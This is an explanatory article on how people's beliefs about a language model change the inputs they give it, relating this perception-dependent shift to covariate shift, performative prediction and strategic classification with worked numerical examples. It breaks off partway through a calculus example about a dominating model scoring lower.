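# How people's beliefs about a model change the inputs it receives, and how to measure those beliefs

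## What does it mean for beliefs about a model to change its inputs?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Many of the inputs to general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come from people. What people believe a model can do partly determines whether they use it, which tasks they give it and how they phrase their requests. A person who comes to think better or worse of a model may therefore send it different inputs, even though the model has not changed. The usual way of scoring models leaves out this effect because it treats the inputs as fixed, whatever people believe.

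### The score on a fixed test set

Most evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The procedure, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes it in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is to split the data in two, let developers do anything they like with the training part, and rank their models on the test part. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the score that this produces as

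Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Here x is an input, f is the model and f(x) is its answer. The function t scores the answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise (a graded score would also work). The weight p(x) is x's share of all inputs. Summing over every x gives the proportion of correct answers, so common inputs count more than rare ones. The assumption at issue is that p(x) does not depend on f, so the deployment distribution is fixed and the same for every model evaluated.

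For a specialised program the assumption is reasonable. If a company builds a model only to tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones, the model will receive product reviews, and a large sample of them is a fair test. The reviews may come to differ from the sample over time, but they will still be product reviews.

A general-purpose model has no such natural sample. Nobody can list all the tasks people might give it, and many everyday ones, such as answering a client's email, lack a well-defined benchmark. Averaging over everything people ask of language models doesn't solve the problem, because people ask different things of different models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, found that roleplay made up about 52% of the text that open-source models processed. For open-source models from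 China, roleplay made up about 33%, and programming and technology together made up 39%. Use also varies between models from the same company. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that paying users of the Claude chat service chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. A test set that matched the traffic of one of these models would therefore misrepresent the traffic of another.

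### Inputs that people choose

Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x|f), the human deployment distribution. The h stands for human, and the vertical bar reads "given", so h(x|f) is the share that input x makes up of everything people choose to give to model f. The score becomes

Σₓ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

This is the model's human-deployed performance, its average success on the inputs people actually give it. The model now affects the sum in two ways. A better model gets more answers right, which raises t. A different model may also attract different questions, which changes h, and a fixed test set cannot measure that second effect.

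Suppose a business owner has 60 sets of meeting notes to summarise and 40 client emails to answer each week, and could give any of them to a model. The model would produce an acceptable summary 95% of the time and an acceptable email 70% of the time. On a test set with the same mix of jobs, it would score 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70, or 85%. The same model's human-deployed performance would be 95% if the owner trusted it only with the notes, and 70% if the owner trusted it only with the emails.

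The idea in this form comes from Vafa and colleagues, who presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They describe it as a kind of distribution shift, or mismatch between the inputs in a test and the inputs in use, "one that depends on a human's perception of the model". They aim to measure the beliefs that lead to this shift with a survey of some 19,000 judgments. We can call it perception-dependent shift. It is related to covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answers to them do not, and to performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment alters the data they are later judged on. Because of this shift, a model that is at least as good as another on every question can still rank below it once people choose which questions to ask each model.

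h(x|f) can differ between two models for reasons other than people's beliefs about them. *State of AI* partly attributes the popularity of open models for roleplay to their lighter content filters, and Anthropic notes that Opus costs more per unit of text and that its users may be saving their allowance for harder work. A person can know exactly how good two models are and still send easy jobs to the cheaper one. To isolate the effect of beliefs, researchers have to keep the model, its price and its rules constant, change only what people believe about it, and see whether the inputs change.

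Records of ordinary use rarely allow that, but they do show how much the two kinds of score can differ. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives every model a fixed set of tasks and estimates the task length, in hours of human work, at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 2 hours. Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of its *Economic Index*, made a similar calculation from tasks that customers had chosen themselves and brought mostly to the same model. The estimate was about 3.5 hours for requests through the company's programming interface, which mainly businesses use, and about 19 hours for conversations on its chat service. Anthropic attributes this partly to users bringing the tasks they are more confident will work. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people in a conversation also break long jobs into steps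 and correct the model as they go, the 19 hours is extrapolated from a fitted line, and Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded. We would expect a gap like this if people's beliefs about a model affect which tasks they bring to it, but the gap does not measure how large that effect is.

### From belief to input and back

People first form beliefs about a model from what they have seen or heard of it. Before the first request, that may be a leaderboard position, a launch announcement or a colleague's recommendation. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, showed 162 people a page describing the model they were about to use. A third read an accurate description, a third read a description of a stronger model, and a third read a description of a weaker one. Before using the model, the group told to expect a stronger one rated its intelligence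 at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, while the group told to expect a weaker one rated it at 4.79. People also differ in how readily they trust machines in general. In an experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people's initial estimates of the assistant's accuracy were about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of trust in automation.

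The result is a belief of success, b(x|f), which is the probability a person assigns to model f answering input x correctly. There is one such probability for every possible input, so no one could check them all. The business owner has seen the model write a few good summaries, assumes the next one will be good too, and guesses how well it will handle emails.

A decision rule then turns the belief into action. The simplest rule is to hand over the task if b(x|f) is above some threshold τ. Vafa and colleagues treat this as one possible rule among many, and they tie the threshold to how much mistakes matter. Suppose that using a correct answer is worth 1 to the owner and avoiding a wrong answer is worth α. Handing the task over then has an expected value of b, and holding it back has an expected value of α(1 − b). Handing over is the better choice when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is the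 deployment threshold. This threshold is 50% if the two are worth the same and 90% if avoiding a wrong answer is worth nine times as much.

The owner who delegates note summaries but not emails may not think the model is worse at emails. Suppose the owner believes it has an 80% chance of doing either job well. A poor summary wastes a few minutes, so the owner delegates summaries if the chance of success is above 50%. A poor email may lose a client, so the owner requires 90% for emails. Anyone inferring beliefs from behaviour has to account for the stakes, because different beliefs or different stakes can produce the same pattern of delegation.

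The threshold also depends on the alternative, which is often doing the job oneself. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work through 30 questions each, in grammar, travel planning and interpreting pictures, with a simulated assistant that gave scripted answers. On each question, participants could answer themselves or delegate to the assistant. Those who believed more strongly in its accuracy delegated more, though at a given level of belief, those with more confidence in themselves delegated less. An owner who is confident in her own emails will therefore need a stronger belief in a model's accuracy before she lets it write them.

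The model receives only the work that passes the rule, as often as the person has such work, and the person sees how the model does only on that work. If the owner never hands over an email, she gets no evidence about how well the model writes them, so an unduly low opinion of its emails can last indefinitely. If her opinion is too high, she will get bad emails and have a chance of noticing the problem. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues got more feedback than people ordinarily do, because they saw the assistant's answer and the right answer every time, even when they had chosen to answer themselves.

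Even with such full feedback, participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction after each answer by only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, prescribes. They also carried beliefs from one kind of task to the next. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher, although the assistant's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the other. In the same way, a run of good summaries might raise the owner's opinion of the model's emails, perhaps enough to cross the threshold and change the inputs again.

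The loop makes success rates in use hard to interpret over time. Anthropic notes that a more capable model need not show a higher success rate in its usage data, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of the same tasks. A flat success rate could mean that the model hasn't improved, or that users' tasks have become harder as it improved.

### Three decisions

Beliefs can change the inputs at three points, each of which leaves different traces. The first is when a person decides whether to use the model at all. If she has heard that such systems make things up and decides not to subscribe, h(x|f) won't include her notes or emails, because it covers only what people send. The distribution across all users therefore depends on who has been put off. Anthropic's *Learning curves* found that people who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters,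 compared with 44% for the newest users, so the mix of users can affect the inputs. Beliefs are only one possible cause of this difference, and early adopters may instead have had more technical jobs. As Anthropic says, its data also exclude people who signed up a year ago and have since left, a group that probably includes many of the disappointed users.

After subscribing, the owner decides which tasks to give the model. Vafa and colleagues' meeting-notes example was meant to illustrate this second decision, which has been studied the longest. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) collected about ten responses on each of 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading a child a bedtime story. Respondents said how much of the task they would leave to an AI system, on a four-step scale from nothing to everything, and rated it for motivation, difficulty, risk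 and trust. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the machine's ability to do the task, which is close to what b(x|f) expresses. The correlation was 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking an expert. Trust that the machine would act in their interests had the next strongest correlation. On average, respondents did not want full automation for any task.

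These were opinions about an unspecified machine, and a correlation between opinions cannot show that changing a belief would change a choice. But *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a survey of 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. Greater trust in the agent again went with wanting to automate more, as did expecting to save money. People who feared that automation would take the fulfilment out of an activity wanted to automate it less. b(x|f) alone cannot explain this last result, since a person may be certain that a model would write a good letter to an old friend and still want to write it themselves.

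The third decision is how to word a request and how long to pursue it. This too belongs to h(x|f), because x is the full text that the model receives, so two phrasings of the same job are different inputs. The owner may paste in her notes with a one-line instruction and take the first summary that comes back. If she does try the model on a delicate email, she may explain the client's history, specify the tone and go through several drafts. Morabito and colleagues observed this directly by varying a model's description independently of the model itself. When the task was to make up funny phrases from sets of initials, people who overestimated their model sent more messages, which were shorter and closer together. Those who underestimated it wrote fewer, longer messages and worked with it more as a partner. The difference was smaller when people wrote a message applying for a sales job, the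 task closest to the owner's emails, and weak and inconsistent when they reproduced a picture. Across all three tasks, the quality of the finished work depended on the model's actual capability and not on its description.

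## How does this differ from covariate shift, domain shift and performative prediction?

A model's inputs in use can differ from its test inputs for many reasons unrelated to what people think of it. Researchers have named the common kinds of mismatch and have remedies for some of them. Covariate shift is the closest in form to perception-dependent shift, and one formula can describe both, but the usual remedy for covariate shift requires knowing the inputs in use. Performative prediction is closer in substance because the model changes the data, but its usual form assumes that the data depend only on the model and not on what people believe about it.

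### Four kinds of distribution shift

The definitions compare two distributions over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the right answer to it. Here q is the distribution in the test set and p is the distribution in use. Much of the literature compares training data with later data instead, but the definitions are the same. The probability of a pair is the probability of the input times the probability of the answer given that input: p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). It also equals p(y) · p(x|y). The kinds of shift differ in which of these factors change.

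- Covariate shift: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x). The mix of inputs changes, but the right answer to each input does not. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a vision model learns from daytime images and then has to work at night.
- Label shift: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y). The mix of right answers changes, but the inputs that go with each answer do not. In an epidemic more patients have flu, though flu causes the same symptoms as before.
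- Concept shift: q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x), while q(x) = p(x). The inputs are the same, but the right answers change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen where a class is relative to some frame of reference, as "expensive" is relative to current prices.
- Domain shift: q(x, y) ≠ p(x, y). Any of the pieces may change. A hospital might buy a model that another hospital developed with different scanners and different patients.

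Domain shift is the broadest of these terms. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes it using two joint distributions, one for the source domain, where the model learned, and one for the target domain, where people use it. Real cases often mix the narrower kinds of shift, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics find covariate shift or label shift alone insufficient for common tasks. In *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, Lemberger and Panico (2020) add a case where the inputs are distorted in an unknown way, as by a scratched lens. The narrow definitions are still useful because they specify what carries over from testing to use. If nothing is certain to carry over, labelled data from the target domain is necessary, as *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) points out.

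### Correcting a score by weighting

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the data, as survey researchers do. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of asking people on a city's main square whether the city is overpopulated. You will mostly meet people who live in the centre, so you will hear "yes" too often. You can correct for this by giving more weight to answers from the outskirts and less to answers from the centre. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that when the statistical model is imperfect and the sample is large, the best weight for an observation is its density in the whole population divided by its density in the sample.

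The same weights can correct a test score:

Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f(x)) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · t(x, f(x))

The left side is the score on the inputs in use. The right side weights each test item by p(x)/q(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. The two sides are equal because the q's cancel.

The business owner's model succeeds on 95% of meeting notes and 70% of emails, so it scores 85% on a test that is 60% notes and 40% emails. If its actual work is 90% notes and 10% emails, each note in the test gets a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and each email gets 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The weighted score is 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.70 = 92.5%, which is what the model would score on the new mix.

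This works only if the right answers stay the same and the tester knows p(x) or has a sample of inputs from which to estimate the ratio. The test must also cover every kind of input that can occur in use. If it contained no emails, q(x) would be zero for every email, and no weighting of the other items could show how the model performs on emails.

Having very few emails is almost as bad. If a test of 1,000 items includes 10 emails, and emails make up half of the work in use, each email needs a weight of 50. Those 10 emails determine half of the score, so chance will typically move the score by about 7 percentage points. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, note that training with the full weights is unstable when samples are small. One compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which pulls extreme weights towards 1.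 The result is slightly wrong on average but varies less.

### A target that depends on beliefs

When the owner stops sending emails to a model, what counts as a good reply to any particular email stays the same. Only the mix of inputs changes, so perception-dependent shift has the form of covariate shift, with h(x|f) in place of p(x). If we knew h(x|f), we could weight each test item by h(x|f)/q(x) to get the human-deployed performance.

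It helps to separate the work people have from the part of it they hand over. Let r(x) be input x's share of all the work that people could give to a model, and let s(x|f) be the chance that they give it to model f. Then

h(x|f) = r(x) · s(x|f) / Σᵤ r(u) · s(u|f)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs u and makes the shares add up to 1. A tax deadline changes r, because people suddenly have more questions about tax. A change in what people believe about the model changes s.

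The owner is in effect selecting a sample of her work, and selection can break the assumption that the right answer for a given input stays the same. Kimura and Hino's condition for correcting a selected sample with weights is that the chance of selecting an item may depend on the input but, given the input, not on the right answer. Suppose the owner knows that one client is offended by first names, so she writes to that client herself. An email from that client may need a different reply than an identical email from someone else, and the model receives only the second. So perception-dependent shift is exactly a covariate shift only if x contains everything that determines a good answer.

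A shift caused by people's beliefs differs from ordinary covariate shift because the target distribution depends on the model. Images taken at night are equally dark whichever vision model a company installs, so p(x) is the same for every model. But people choose inputs based on what they believe about a model f, so the distribution of those inputs, h(x|f), depends on f. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark for a specialised model can also fail to resemble real use, but in that case the target is the same for every model.

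Two models can therefore have different target distributions. If the owner trusts one model with notes and emails and another only with notes, each model's score needs its own weights. Scoring both on a single mix shows which would do better on the same work. A buyer may also want to know which will do better on the work it gets, and a single mix doesn't show that.

The target also doesn't exist until people know about the model. A company can't collect the requests people will make of a model they have never heard of, whereas it can photograph a street at night before it installs a camera there. Any records it has from an older model reflect what people thought that model could do. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) draws a similar contrast between domain adaptation research, which can assume some data from a fixed target, and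 performative prediction, where the target exists only once someone has chosen a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. When inputs depend on beliefs, people must also form an opinion of the chosen model before the target exists.

Finally, h(x|f) can change while the model stays the same. A new name, an advertising campaign or a news story about an embarrassing mistake may change what people send, so weights that were right in March could be wrong in April.

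### Performative prediction

Some predictions change what they predict. If a bank's model gives a borrower a high risk of default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such cases. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix how it behaves, and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using the model with those parameters. D is the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its average loss, or error, on the data that it brings about:

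PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is an input-outcome pair, ℓ is the loss, and E means the average. The parameters appear in both the loss and the distribution, just as the model appears twice in the formula for human-deployed performance.

A model can be the best in two senses. It is performatively stable if deploying it produces data on which no other model would do better. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any model, with each model judged on the data its own deployment produces. Perdomo and colleagues show how the two can differ with an example about a biased coin, which *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) retells as a lending problem.

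There are two equally common kinds of applicant. The bank predicts that the stronger kind will repay with probability 0.5 + θ and the weaker kind with probability 0.5 − θ. Their actual repayment probabilities are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, where μ is half the gap between them before any prediction and ε is how strongly the prediction affects repayment. Let μ and ε both be 0.2.

The bank first trains its model on data that no prediction has affected, in which 70% of stronger applicants repay. When it acts on a prediction of 70%, the rate rises to 74%. It retrains on the new data and predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the rate both settle at 75%, where the model is stable.

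The optimal model predicts an 83.3% chance of repayment for the stronger applicants, but only 76.7% of them repay. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because it widens the gap in repayment rates between the two kinds of applicant, which makes repayment easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. It doesn't always converge. In one of their examples, any prediction above one half makes the outcome 0 and any prediction below one half makes it 1, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

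Performative risk can therefore fall in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call learning and steering in their review of the field, *Performative Prediction*. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. In the lending example, switching from the stable to the optimal model raises the error on current applicants from 0.188 to 0.194, but the applicants then change and the error falls to 0.183. Steering can also raise human-deployed performance. A company could raise its model's success rate from 85% to 95% by convincing the owner that the model is hopeless at emails. The model would be no better, and she would miss out on the 70% of emails that it could have written acceptably.

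The two theories coincide in one case, when beliefs depend only on the model and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Performative risk is then 1 minus human-deployed performance, and perception-dependent shift is a special case of performative prediction in which only the inputs respond to the model.

But people's beliefs also depend on things other than the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues state that using the same model at two times must produce the same distribution. Their condition for retraining to converge requires the distance between two distributions to be at most a constant times the distance between the two models' parameters. Renaming a model doesn't change its parameters, so under this condition the distribution can't change either. To represent the effect of a new name, we have to write the inputs as a function of beliefs, and let beliefs depend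 on the name, the advertising and the answers people have seen. Vafa and colleagues take the first of these steps by making h depend on b(x|f). Their notation includes only the model f, so anything else that affects people's beliefs about it has to enter as a change in b.

### When people respond to a model they cannot see

Some work on performative prediction already drops the assumption that people react to a model's exact parameters. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) calls that assumption unrealistic for most situations, since institutions usually keep their models private and people see only some predictions. One of several weaker assumptions it describes, from work by Mofakhami and colleagues, is that the data depend only on the model's outputs, so two models that give the same output to every input lead to the same data.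 Another, called outcome performativity, is that what happens to a person depends only on the prediction for that person. For example, a school may give extra help to a pupil with a low predicted chance of graduating, whatever the model predicts for others.

People also take time to react. To model this delay, the survey describes a transition map, from work by Brown and colleagues, in which the next distribution depends on both the model and the previous distribution, so a model's past can affect its present inputs. However, none of these versions includes a model's name or reputation. Under Mofakhami and colleagues' assumption, a renamed model still receives the same data because its outputs are the same.

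Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues come closer to accounting for beliefs by separating the disclosed model, with parameters θ_D, from the model that makes the decisions, with parameters θ_M. People respond to the disclosed model, but the institution's loss comes from the one in use, so the risk is the average of ℓ(z; θ_M) with z drawn from D(θ_D). For instance, an airline may show one price on a comparison site and charge another on its own site.

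In the lending example, suppose the bank discloses a model that predicts stronger applicants will certainly repay and weaker ones will certainly default. The two groups' repayment rates then become 80% and 20%. If the bank privately predicts those rates, its error is 0.16, lower than it could achieve with any single model that it both disclosed and used. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues conclude that the feedback depends on "what users are led to believe those models are". In their framework, though, the institution picks the disclosed model and people respond to it exactly. The owner's impression of a chatbot is vaguer. It may not correspond to any possible model, and her colleague may have a different impression.

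A related literature, on strategic classification, studies people who change their own data to get a favourable decision. A loan applicant might open extra credit cards because the bank's model rewards it, although the cards don't make repayment any more likely. In the standard version, an applicant with data x submits whatever u maximises

f(u) − c(x, u)

where f(u) is +1 for approval and −1 for rejection, and c(x, u) is the cost of changing x into u. Approval is worth 2 more than rejection, so nobody pays more than 2 for it. Perdomo and colleagues show that this is a special case of performative prediction.

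The standard version assumes that applicants know f. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021), applicants estimate f from what happened to people they know, and respond to that estimate. Suppose a bank approves scores of 700 and above, and applicants can raise their scores by up to 40 points, but they conclude from their friends' results that the cutoff is 690. Someone at 665 would have gone to 700 but stops at 690, and the bank rejects them. Someone at 695 does nothing, and the bank rejects them too. The estimate is wrong only about scores from 690 to 699, but it changes the outcome for everyone who started between 660 and 699.

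Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the bank's error the price of opacity. They find that it can be very large but also negative, since some of the people who misjudge the cutoff wouldn't have repaid. In their experiments with real loan data, secrecy was more harmful to people with few social connections, who had less information to learn from.

Later work varies what applicants know. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), applicants see only past decision rules, and in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the institution releases truthful but partial information. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes that applicants know only that the classifier is one of several, and that they prepare for the worst. For example, a firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving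 or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are already good at both have an advantage, and in some settings the firm decides more accurately than it could if nobody had prepared. Applicants' mistakes can also help an institution. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives a condition under which a firm that ignores applicants' biases loses less than it would if they were fully rational.

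The idea that people respond to their beliefs about a model is therefore older than Vafa and colleagues' paper. But an applicant wants approval, even if that is the wrong decision, and has beliefs about what the model rewards, whereas the business owner wants a correct answer and has beliefs about where the model succeeds. The business owner can also act on her beliefs without changing any data, by not giving the model a task.

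Some research does cover that kind of choice. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024), people decide whether to apply. In *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024), they cannot change their data but can choose which services to use and how much to use each one. But in both papers, people are still seeking a favourable decision about themselves.

### The software engineers' version

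Software engineers describe how a system is used with an operational profile, which lists the demands users make on the system and the probability of each. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommends using the profile to decide where to focus development and testing. The profile can also help explain misleading test results. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in beta testing, a trial before general release, differed from what its engineers had expected. They attributed the difference to the operational profile.

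A fault matters only when somebody triggers it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each showed up about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years would prevent ten over the same period.

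Zhao computes the probability of failure by adding the probabilities of the demands on which the software fails. This equals 1 minus the fixed test score from the previous section when p(x) is the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to language models. Zhao reports that in that paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was 90% like the first test and 10% like the second would see a success rate of about 87%, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

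An operational profile records which demands occur and how often, but not why. A profile built from a language model's logs estimates h(x|f) for that model, so it already reflects people's beliefs about that model. Engineers who reuse it for the next model assume that people will ask the new model for the same things.

### Hard cases

When a company launches its model in a country where people do different work and write in another language, r(x) changes even if they think the same of the model as customers elsewhere. This is ordinary covariate shift, and the company can prepare for it by collecting local examples. Some right answers also change. The standard rate of VAT differs between Britain and Germany, for example, so the launch brings concept shift too unless the input includes the country. Beliefs contribute to the change only if people in the new country differ from people elsewhere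 in how well they expect the model to do. A larger share of legal questions after the launch is not evidence of different expectations, because people there may just have more legal questions.

Loan applicants who change their data to pass fit the definition of perception-dependent shift, since they act on what they believe about the model. But the belief of success b(x|f) doesn't describe them. An applicant who opens extra credit cards may think the model is wrong to raise her score for them, and she doesn't decide whether the bank uses the model. If she takes a second job instead, she may become more likely to repay, in which case the correct answer changes along with the input. Strategic classification fits her better, with the amendment by Ghalme and colleagues that she responds to her estimate of the model.

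If a company gives the same model a new name, and the price, the rules and users' circumstances stay the same, any change in the inputs must come from users' beliefs about the model. Neither the distribution map D(θ) nor a map based on the model's behaviour can represent this change. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues' framework can, if we treat the name as part of what the company discloses. Morabito and colleagues' experiment with descriptions came close to this case.

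A user who rewords a request after a bad answer is harder to classify. She may have concluded that the model misses anything she doesn't spell out, which is a change of belief. Or she may have noticed that she forgot to attach the notes, which is not evidence about the model. Either way the input changes, and Zhao's concern is that successive answers are then not independent evidence about reliability. Her next unrelated task can help separate the two explanations. If she spells everything out from the start, her belief has probably changed, but if she goes back to one-line requests, she was probably only fixing the earlier request.

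Experts may also leave after one public failure. In *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023), users drop out when a model makes a mistake about them, and in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), people move towards services that are more accurate for them. In both cases, a person's own experience of the service is enough to explain their choice. After a public failure, most of the experts who leave have changed their beliefs because they read about a bad answer, without ever receiving one themselves.

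The people who stay may ask the same questions as before, in which case the shift comes entirely from the change in who is asking. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a distribution map of this kind, in which the model changes each group's share of the data but not the data within each group. Suppose experts send 20% of the questions and get correct answers to 60% of them, while everyone else gets correct answers to 90%. The overall success rate is 84%. If a public failure drives the experts away, the rate rises to 90%. The experts may stay away even after the company repairs the fault, so two identical models could receive different questions because only one had once failed in public.

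In the table, the inputs in use are the target against which someone wants to judge the model.

| | What changes | What stays the same | What the data in use depend on | Can anyone sample the inputs in use before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The right answer to each input | Circumstances outside the model | Often |
| Label shift | The mix of right answers | The inputs that go with each answer | Circumstances outside the model | Often |
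| Concept shift | The right answers to the same inputs | The mix of inputs | Circumstances outside the model | Often, but someone must find the new answers |
| Domain shift | Any of these | Nothing for certain | Circumstances outside the model | Often |
| Performative prediction | Inputs, outcomes or both | The response to a given model | The model's parameters, in the usual form | Only by simulating the response |
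| Strategic classification | The data people submit about themselves | The right decision about each person, in the standard form | The model, or people's estimate of it | Only by simulating the response |
| Perception-dependent shift | The inputs people choose to send | The right answer to each input | What people believe about the model | Only from people who already know of the model |

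## Can a better model do worse once people choose its inputs?

A model can answer everything a weaker model can and still get a smaller share of its questions right, if people give it harder questions. Vafa and colleagues prove this is possible and give an example from mathematics. In that example, however, the better model supplies twice as many right answers, so a lower success rate doesn't always mean people are worse off.

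### Dominance

Which of two models is better can depend on the questions. Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem by using a strict standard. Model f₂ dominates model f₁ if f₂ answers correctly every question that f₁ answers correctly:

{x : t(x, f₁(x)) = 1} ⊆ {x : t(x, f₂(x)) = 1}

If both models face the same questions, f₂ cannot score lower. Take any question x. If f₁ answers it correctly, so does f₂, and both score 1. If f₁ gets it wrong, f₁ scores 0 and f₂ scores 0 or 1. So t(x, f₂(x)) is at least t(x, f₁(x)) for every x. Multiplying both by p(x), which is never negative, and adding up over all questions gives

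Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f₂(x)) ≥ Σₓ p(x) · t(x, f₁(x))

This holds for every fixed p(x). The difference between the two scores is the total weight of the questions that only f₂ gets right.

The argument fails when people choose the inputs, because the two sums may then have different weights. Suppose f₂ gets at least one question wrong, which we can call z, and f₁ gets at least one right, which we can call z′. These are different questions, since f₂ must also answer z′ correctly. Now suppose people ask f₂ only z and ask f₁ only z′:

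h(z|f₂) = 1, so f₂ scores 0

h(z′|f₁) = 1, so f₁ scores 1

The dominating model gets everything wrong and the weaker model gets everything right. This proves that the ranking can reverse, but not that it often does, because the proof allows h to depend on the model in any way. Few people would keep asking a model the one question it fails. People could also ask f₂ only z′ and f₁ only z, which would give the opposite result.

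Biswas and colleagues conclude from their experiment that beliefs about accuracy drive delegation more than accuracy itself does. If those beliefs are well calibrated, they limit how far the better model's accuracy can fall below the worse model's on the questions each receives. Suppose people give a model a question only when they think it has at least a 90% chance of answering correctly, and these estimates are right on average. Every model then answers at least 90% of its questions correctly, so a dominating model can trail by at most 10 percentage points.

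Real upgrades seldom dominate the models they replace. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an upgrade that does so a "globally compatible update". They trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved overall performance, but one new model, which predicted deaths in hospital, got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right.

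Newer language models also get some cases wrong that older versions got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of models that judge the relevance of search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had judged correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these new errors negative flips and found no signal that predicts them in general.

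If we assume dominance, new errors cannot explain a worse result, and an upgrade cannot lower the success rate of someone who keeps giving the model exactly the same tasks. Any fall must come from a change in the tasks they give it.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, workers had to say whether each of 150 objects was defective. They could accept an AI assistant's recommendation, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves and earn nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if the assistant had at least an 80% chance of being right. The assistant was right 80% of the time overall, and workers could learn where it failed, for example on blue squares.

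Halfway through, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better than they would have without the update if it introduced no new errors, but worse if it did, because what they had learned about the assistant was then out of date. An update with no new errors might, for example, leave the assistant failing only on small blue squares.

### The calculus example

Suppose a user has 100 questions in arithmetic, 100 in single-variable calculus and 100 in multivariable calculus. Model 1 can answer all the arithmetic questions and nothing else. Model 2 can answer all the arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions, but none of the single-variable calculus questions. Model 2 therefore dominates Model 1.

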